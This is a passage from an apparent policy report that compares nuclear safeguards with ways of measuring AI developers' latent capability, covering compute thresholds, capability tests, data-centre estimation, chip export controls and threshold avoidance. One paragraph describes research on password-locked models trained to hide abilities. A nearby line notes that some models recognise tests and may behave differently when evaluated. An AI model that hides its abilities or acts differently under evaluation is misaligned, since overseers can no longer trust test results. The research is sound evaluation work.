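American officials may therefore have been roughly right about what Saddam wanted in the long run, but they were badly wrong about what he could do. Their beliefs about his intent influenced how they read ambiguous evidence of capability, such as the tubes. Inspectors who counted equipment and material did better. Levite and Dalton mention Iraqi nuclear scientists who had promised Saddam faster progress than was technically possible, so insiders might not have been more reliable.

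### Iran up to the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Governments largely agreed about Iran's nuclear material but disagreed about its intent. An exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, later US assessments consistently concluded that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

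Meanwhile the stockpile grew. By June 2025 it included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain

$$\frac{440.9 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6$$

significant quantities of uranium-235. This fits a warning by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it decided to. He added that this did not mean it had one.

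Iran has always insisted that its programme is peaceful, and its officials argued that the treaty permitted everything they were doing. Levite and Dalton reply that the stockpile had no plausible civilian use and that Iran was using its position at the nuclear threshold for political ends. Levite was a senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission from 2002 to 2007, so he is not a neutral judge of Iran, but inspectors' measurements support their claim about the stockpile.

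On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at two undeclared sites. The finding did not require proof that anyone meant to build a bomb. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in about a week later. Levite and Dalton think Israel acted because it had apparently concluded that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. Both countries went to war over the same stockpile, although the American assessment of Iran's intent had been considerably milder.

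The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the nuclear program. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of uranium this highly enriched, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. After the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, the IAEA lost track of the declared material at all of Iran's sites, including those it had still been able to visit. Inspectors went to the Bushehr power station in September but still have no access to the bombed sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they also don't know the location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared on June 12, 2025, and that they were due to visit on the day the first attacks began.

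Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites, and that information about them must stay confidential. The argument is convenient for Iran, but a government that tells inspectors where its plants are may also be helping an enemy target them. Safeguards work only if governments expect to be safer with inspectors than without them.

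### Whether latency pays

Some countries may stay near the threshold because they expect to gain from it. An enemy might hesitate to attack a country that could respond by building a bomb, and an ally might offer the country protection to keep it from building one. Levite and Dalton think this worked for Sweden, which explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection.

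*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) statistically compared countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants with countries that did not, using records of military disputes, sanctions and international bargaining. Nearly 30 countries have had such plants, and only nine went on to build a bomb. The results suggest that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Countries with these plants were about as likely as others to be the target of a violent dispute and no better at getting their demands met, but they were more likely to face American sanctions.

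Their prediction that latency was more likely to damage Iran's economy and security than to improve them has held up well. Iran has since suffered heavy sanctions and two rounds of bombing. But other researchers disagree about deterrence. Fuhrmann and a co-author found in 2015, with different data and methods, that latent countries were less likely to be targets. He now argues that latency can deter if the country can make fissile material, can reassure others that it is not already arming, and has a great deal at stake. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, also thinks that countries get at least some deterrence from being on the brink of a weapon, though he calls latency a slippery concept.

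The statistics could miss a deterrent effect because countries with dangerous neighbours may be more likely to build these plants. Suppose a plant cuts such a country's yearly chance of attack from 10 percent to 6 percent, and countries without plants in safer places also face 6 percent. A simple comparison would show no deterrence even though the plants work. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can't measure every threat. The data also put Japan and Iran in the same category because both had the plants. American sanctions may have been a response to suspicious behaviour by some countries with the plants, rather than to capability alone.

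### Weapons that treaties define by purpose

The ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are too common to account for in the same way, so diplomats wrote treaties that restrict them according to their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the type and quantity must fit those purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

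This makes the bans broad. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was one of the first gas weapons of the First World War. A government may own as much of it as its waterworks need, but it breaks the convention if it uses chlorine as a weapon, as investigators concluded that Syria's air force did when it dropped a cylinder on the town of Douma in 2018. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on a list.

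The disadvantage of a test based on purpose is that an inspector who finds a tank of chemicals has to work out what it is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also uses lists and quantities. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and must declare plants that make or use other listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit many of these plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A member that did would have to present its suspicions publicly and might be wrong.

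The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Violations are hard to detect because a small sample of a microbe can multiply into a large stock within days, and the same equipment makes vaccines. Governments negotiated for years over a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. Without inspections, the ban had already failed to stop the Soviet Union, which helped write the convention and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992.

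A ban based on purpose can be comprehensive but almost impossible to verify. The Chemical Weapons Convention works better than the Biological Weapons Convention largely because it ties its ban to amounts that inspectors can check. A law against training AI models for criminal attacks would be hard to verify, like the biological convention, unless it also required companies to declare something measurable.

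### What makes fissile material countable

Nuclear inspectors succeed in large part because every nuclear weapon, whatever its design, needs several kilograms of fissile material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials hardly occur in nature, so a country has to get them from someone who has made them or make them itself, which takes large plants and scarce equipment.

Inspectors can also keep track of nuclear material through bookkeeping. Nobody can copy it, so a kilogram that leaves one store must be somewhere else or be missing. It decays so slowly that a stock measured this year will still be there in twenty years. It gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and handling it leaves particles that are hard to clean up. Inspectors found such particles at the undeclared Iranian sites years after the work there had apparently ended.

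Model weights have almost none of these properties, so proposals for inspecting AI developers usually start with chips. But even nuclear material is becoming harder to control. Levite and Dalton warn that centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide than the treaty's negotiators expected. And the IAEA has never been able to count the parts of a weapons programme that most resemble AI development, such as calculations, computer models and the knowledge of skilled staff.

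## How well a developer's latent capability can be measured

Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of material, and the nearest thing that an AI regulator can count is computing. The time a developer needs to carry out a given number of operations depends on its chips:

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of chips and $s$ is the number of operations each chip can perform per second. Utilisation, $u$, is the share of that speed the chips reach, which is below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They reach 10²⁶ operations, the limit in California and New York, in about 29 days, and the EU's limit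 of 10²⁵ in about 3 days.

According to Epoch AI, a cluster of this size, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, existed by September 2024, and the record size for a data centre has doubled about every seven months since. The 29-day figure also depends on the number format the developer uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. An H100 handles these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which would cut the time to about two weeks.

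A regulator can use this calculation to estimate how soon a law might apply to a developer, but not how soon the developer might build a model with a dangerous ability. Breakout time ends when a country has enough uranium for a bomb, and nothing comparable happens when a training run passes 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above this threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces the number to President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

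The calculation also leaves out data, staff and methods. A company that started from someone else's published model could need far less time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and this cluster could perform 1 percent of 10²⁶ operations in about seven hours.

### Training compute as a proxy for ability

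Critics of compute limits often cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI (2024) trained with the same reinforcement learning as its larger model o1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1-mini scored 70.0 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for o1 and 44.6 percent for o1-preview, an early version of o1. But o1-mini solved only 28.7 percent of high-school-level hacking exercises, compared with 43.0 percent for o1-preview, and o1-mini was also weak on facts outside science. A small model can nearly match a large one at the skills its developer concentrates on and still be well behind at others.

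Larger models have not always scored higher on broader measures either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On that scale, o1-mini scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much bigger model that OpenAI released five months later. GPT-5 scores 2.65, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

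That comparison covers only the final training run, but developers also use a great deal of computing for experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, compared with perhaps $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. A legal limit on a single run therefore does not cover most of the computing used to develop a model.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the mismatch between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning training raised scores on mathematics and science tests by as much as ten times more pretraining would have. That training added little to total compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75 percent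 of its pretraining compute. An official tracking only total compute could have seen a rise of a few percent and missed a very large gain in ability.

This share is likely to grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to 28 percent as its models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. If the pattern in these tiny models holds for big ones, total compute could become a better guide again, provided that developers count all of it. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, shows that this is possible. It follows the EU's method and includes the computing done by the 32 chips that scored the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. The total for the larger model was 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU limit. Counting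 would be harder for a model that keeps learning while people use it, a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. A law might then have to count all the computing that the model's users cause.

At present none of these limits counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts, but gives no measurement to support this. The price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). If research tasks follow the same trend, the attack on HAWK that took Anthropic's model about $100,000 of computing in 2026 would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year later.

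Developers can also save compute through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, with smaller models trained on its answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, while a model with 14 billion weights scored 69.7 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that, across many kinds of task, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the EU limit.

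Better algorithms and training data matter more in the long run, because their effects compound. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that $g$ is between 2 and 50. MIRI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that $g$ might be 60 for developers catching up with an ability that already exists. At $g = 10$, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a year. The same fall would take more than three years at $g = 2$ and about seven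 months at $g = 50$. Nobody can narrow the range much, because companies rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models before researchers can track progress on them for long.

Small companies may gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most other improvements tested helped by about the same modest factor at every size. If this is right, much of the measured progress went to companies that could afford large training runs. But the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI is wary of extending the results to runs 100,000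 times larger.

A very large training run is fairly good evidence that a developer can build a strong model, but a small run is poor evidence that it can't. Officials can estimate compute before a model exists, and data-centre operators may be able to confirm it, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to tests as the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every danger.

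### What capability tests measure

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. The tasks may be questions with known answers, programs that have to run, or a simulated network to break into. Ho and colleagues model the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is now the model's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the test and $\alpha$ is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With $\alpha = 1$, a model that improves from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it goes from 27 to 73 percent. If it then improves by the same amount from four units above to six, its score rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. By that point the test is useless for measuring progress.

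FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became too easy to be a useful test within 14 months. The best model scored about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. If a legislature had written the test into law, it would have had to replace the test almost as soon as the law took effect.

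Ho and colleagues partly solve this problem by linking tests through models that have taken several of them, so the scale can continue when one test is no longer useful. However, a single score doesn't show differences between skills. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the group's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

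### How much depends on the tester

The more common worry is that a test understates what a model can do. Epoch AI's study of reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking" first. Epoch AI used other Claude models to estimate how scores rise with pretraining compute. It then calculated how much more pretraining compute the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have needed to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and with three thinking budgets.

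The total gain was equivalent to roughly ten times more pretraining compute, though individual results ranged from 1 to 100 times. About half came from the new model's training and half from letting it think for longer, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Because these gains multiply, each half is a factor of about 3. A tester who left extended thinking off would have missed a gain equivalent to about three times the pretraining compute, even though the model's weights were the same. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers had to guess that the new model was the old one with extra reasoning training.

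*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a test result may be only a lower bound on a model's capability, since the model could score higher with better tools or more computing power. If older models would also score higher, the whole trend needs recalculating.

Testers can also try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training, without using the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, and nobody can write those for tasks beyond human ability.

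Even with perfect elicitation, a model can fail a test by chance. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After 100 straight failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that $p$ is below about 3 percent. If $p$ were 3 percent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

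Outside testers are also limited because companies rarely give them a version without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gets around this with chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but harmless enough for a model to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75 percent right, compared with 55 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o1 complied with only 10 to 15 percent of dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with half. Anyone who looked only at compliance would have judged o1 far less dangerous than GPT-4o, although the two scored about the same on the chemistry questions. Those questions test knowledge, and someone who can answer them may still be unable to make a weapon.

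### Estimating data centres from outside

Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, but they can estimate the computing power that might be used to train one. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, building permits and satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites have rows of fans around the buildings or on the roof. Analysts count and measure the fans, work out how much heat they can remove, and convert this into the electrical power available to the computers. They then divide that power by what each chip uses to estimate the number of chips, often guessing the type of chip from the owner's known purchases.

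Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. In March 2026 one building had new cooling towers, but the analysts did not count it as working because they saw no water vapour above the towers and a crane still stood over the roof. In May they counted it after seeing cars parked in front and signs that the fans were turning. By August they estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of power for computers and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier example, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which could do the same in about two and a half days. Both times assume that a single training run uses the whole site.

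Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. With an error of up to that size, the 36 days for Horinger could be anywhere from 26 to 50. The power estimates are much more precise than estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ by a factor of 25 for a single year.

The bigger problem is that the images leave out important information. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. Analysts miss many smaller sites, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Analysts often don't know which company is renting the chips, and they can't tell from the images whether the chips are being used to train a model or to serve customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite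 Imagery* also notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

Outsiders can learn something about ability from models with public weights, which anyone can test thoroughly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A company with enough hardware to run them can do roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier, even if it has never trained a model.

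### Proposals to verify how chips are used

Inspectors need information from inside the data centre to find out what chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how they produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

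Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a secret training run used 10 percent of a company's chips and inspectors checked 50 at random, the chance of missing it would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. This works only if the company has not tampered with the records or left some chips off the list.

Cloud companies could do part of the work, since they already know who pays for their chips. Ansari discusses proposals to make them check customers' identities and keep records, and warns that this is easier for a few long training jobs than for huge numbers of small requests to a finished model. Ansari judges that companies already have the basic technology for fifteen of twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. None of the twenty would be adequate against a government that ran the model itself and was determined to cheat. These are mostly one person's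 ratings, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

### Chips and fissile material

Chips share some of the properties that help nuclear inspectors, but they lack the most important one.

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Hardly occurs in nature, and few plants can make it | Few companies can make the best ones, but they sell millions a year |
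| Visibility | Gives off radiation and leaves traces, though governments have hidden the plants | Large clusters need power and cooling that satellites can usually see; small ones are easy to hide |
| Countability | Inspectors can weigh it, and nobody can copy it | Inspectors can count them, but must adjust for speed, which rises with each generation |
| Known quantity per danger | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | None |

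The comparison works best for scarcity. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as it could get at home. A government that controls the supply of a few such parts can limit who builds the largest clusters. Still, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so any register would have to track a very large number of chips.

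Counting a developer's chips is of limited use in measuring its latent capability, because chips are equipment for making a model, whereas plutonium is an ingredient of a bomb. Inspectors who remove a country's plutonium also remove its ability to make a bomb from it, but a developer that gives up its chips after training still has the model's weights, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than it did to train it.

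The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that no one knows how many chips a dangerous AI model requires, and the number may fall tenfold in a year. The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb stays within a fairly narrow range from one year to the next because physics constrains it.

### Who can measure each layer

This list ranks the four layers of latent capability from easiest to hardest to measure. It assumes that the inspector can read the developer's records and use its models without safeguards.

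| Layer | Developer | Inspector | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What a model has already done | Very well | Well, from logs or by repeating the task | Only what the company or its customers reveal |
| 2. What better elicitation would bring out | Fairly well, as a minimum | Fairly well, with enough time and computing | Well for public weights, poorly for closed models |
| 3. What further training would add | Roughly, by trying it | Roughly, if allowed to train the model | Hardly at all, except for public weights |
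| 4. What the organisation could build | Poorly, from its own forecasts | Poorly, from its chips, plans and staff | Very poorly, from its chips alone |

The developer has the advantage in every row, but an inspector could come close in the first three. For further training, an inspector could give a team a fixed allowance, such as two weeks and 1 percent of the model's pretraining compute, and see what dangerous skills the team could add to the model. The result would again be a minimum, since a better team might do more.

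A model that nobody has built can't be tested, so the last row depends on forecasts. Outsiders also have their best physical evidence here, because chips and power lines are much easier to see than weights. That evidence is good enough for choosing which companies to inspect, but not for determining what they could build. When Safe Superintelligence receives its new chips from Nvidia, analysts may be able to estimate its computing power from satellite images, but not to tell whether its methods are working.

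## How developers respond to each kind of rule

When a law depends on a measurement, companies have a reason to influence the result. A developer can keep its compute or revenue under a limit, or avoid running a test whose result would cost it money. It can also keep a model inside the company, or word its promises and records so that nobody can prove bad intent. Some of the best evidence comes from other industries, which have had such rules for decades.

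### Staying below a threshold

Whether a developer avoids crossing a revenue threshold depends on how much it would give up by staying below it. For example, a developer with $490 million in yearly revenue might be offered a contract that would take it past a $500 million threshold and add $4 million to its profit. If the duties on large developers cost $6 million a year, it will turn the contract down or postpone it. If the contract would add $40 million, it will sign and accept the duties.

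Nvidia gave up fairly little to comply with the American chip controls of October 2022. The controls covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company made the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In a statement quoted by Verdict, Nvidia said the A800 "meets the US government's clear test for reduced export control". The H800, a modified version of the stronger H100, exchanged data at 300 gigabytes a second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

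In October 2023 officials dropped the condition on data exchange and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 now came under the controls if they were dense enough. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, converts the lower figure to 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is therefore

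$$148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$$

which is 1.3 percent below the line. Since data exchange no longer counted, Nvidia raised its speed to 900 gigabytes a second.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance, so it is much worse for training large models. But how fast a trained model runs depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

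Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip to get around a control threshold and still enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fox Business, *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*). Controls have taken longer in practice. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until 2025, and that August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

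Nvidia also tried to get the limits relaxed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes Nvidia's lobbying over the B30A, a planned chip that would exceed the limits more than 18 times over. In January 2026, officials eased licensing for the H200, which is just below the American frontier, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

The limits still had some effect. Chinese companies got weaker chips than American companies did, and in October 2025 IFP estimated that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. IFP, which supports strict controls, attributes much of that lead to them. A regulator who expects redesigns can update the limits on a fixed schedule, though Nvidia needed only months to produce a new chip.

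### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated what these duties cost, using tax records of many thousands of companies from 1995 to 2007.

In most countries, the number of firms with $n$ employees is roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, so it falls along a smooth curve. The French curve has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above, and then continues at a lower level than before. The bulge suggests that some firms stopped growing to avoid the duties that start at 50 employees. The lower level suggests that the firms that did grow employ fewer people than they otherwise would.

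Garicano and colleagues concluded that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. For a firm with 50 workers who cost €40,000 each, that is €46,000 a year. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

Much of the spike in French firms reporting 49 employees may come from under-reporting. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted employees from payroll records, where false entries can bring heavy fines, the spike disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold.

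Under-reporting worked because unions and employees could usually see only the declared number. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared size passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and found a fainter jump, but their cost estimates were similar because their method relies mainly on the lower level of the curve above 50. Their estimate therefore holds even without the spike, though it still assumes that larger firms obey the law.

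Like a declared headcount, a developer's training compute is self-reported. Satellite images are too imprecise to distinguish a run of 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations from one of 1.05 × 10²⁶, but a cloud company's bills might be precise enough. Revenue is harder to misstate because auditors and tax officials already check it.

### Mergers too small to report

Companies that want to buy a competitor have a stronger motive to stay below a reporting threshold, because officials may block a deal they hear about. In 2001 the main US threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that, among deals that no longer had to be reported, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply.

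Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, so a general boom is an unlikely explanation. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over the next ten years. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* extends the argument to dialysis clinics, where even a small merger can leave local patients with little choice.

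Some companies also adjust the price. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found an unusually large number just below the threshold (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The cluster moved each year when the FTC raised the threshold. They found no cluster among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. Buyers in the suspicious deals paid lower premiums, but they were more likely to keep the seller's chief executive or to promise extra payments later if the business did well. Edwards's purchase of JC Medical for slightly less than the threshold would fit this pattern, though a single deal is weak evidence.

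*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2020) compared drug projects bought in deals up to 10 percent below the reporting threshold with those bought in deals up to 10 percent above it. Buyers discontinued 94.6 percent of the projects below the threshold, compared with 83.3 percent of those above it. They launched 1.8 percent of the projects below the threshold and 9.1 percent of those above it.

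Cunningham and colleagues found no such difference around an invented threshold at another price, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because cheaper projects are worse. The 11-point difference in discontinued projects has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

To counter these tactics, merger law lets officials disregard any arrangement that companies adopt to avoid filing a report, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) discusses a recent deal in which Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip company Groq and agreed to hire its key employees. Apparently neither company filed a report, because Nvidia had not bought Groq's shares or assets. In March 2026 two senators suggested that this was avoidance. A similar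 rule could stop an AI developer from splitting one training run into two to stay below the threshold, but officials would have to prove why the developer split it, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

AI developers have so far shown little reluctance to cross the compute thresholds. xAI crossed them with Grok 3 in 2025. OpenAI apparently used a smaller training run for GPT-5, but better reinforcement learning can explain that without any attempt to avoid the rules. The duties are light, and a better model can be worth billions of dollars. Avoidance is more likely at the revenue thresholds, among growing companies for which an annual audit is a noticeable expense.

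### Not looking

A developer can also avoid learning that its model is dangerous. Suppose a test is worth 5 to the developer because it helps improve the model, but has a 40 percent chance of triggering duties that cost 20. The expected value of running the test is

$$5 - 0.4 \times 20 = -3$$

so the developer will not run it. This holds even for a developer that would gladly pay for the test itself.

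American chemical law had this weakness for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but did not generally require them to look for such evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency could order tests, but usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which is difficult without tests. In 2005 Congress's auditors found that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce since 1979. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

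If a test is compulsory, the developer compares the loss of 3 from testing with the expected penalty for skipping the test. If officials catch half of the developers that skip it, the fine has to be more than 6 to make testing the better choice. A legislature can also presume that an untested model is dangerous. The developer then pays 20 if it does nothing and an expected 8 if it tests, so it will test.

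A developer that has to run a test still has a reason to run it badly. If half-hearted testing lowers the chance of a dangerous test result from 40 to 10 percent, it saves the developer 6, which is more than the whole test was worth. Experience with reasoning models shows that a tester can miss much of a model's ability by giving it too little time to think. Compulsory tests therefore work best when an outsider runs them or at least sets the budget.

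Duties that do not depend on the test result remove the problem. If the developer has to pay 20 either way, the test is worth its full 5 again. But the duties then also fall on the 60 percent of models in this example that are harmless. This is easier to defend for cheap precautions, such as keeping records, than for expensive ones.

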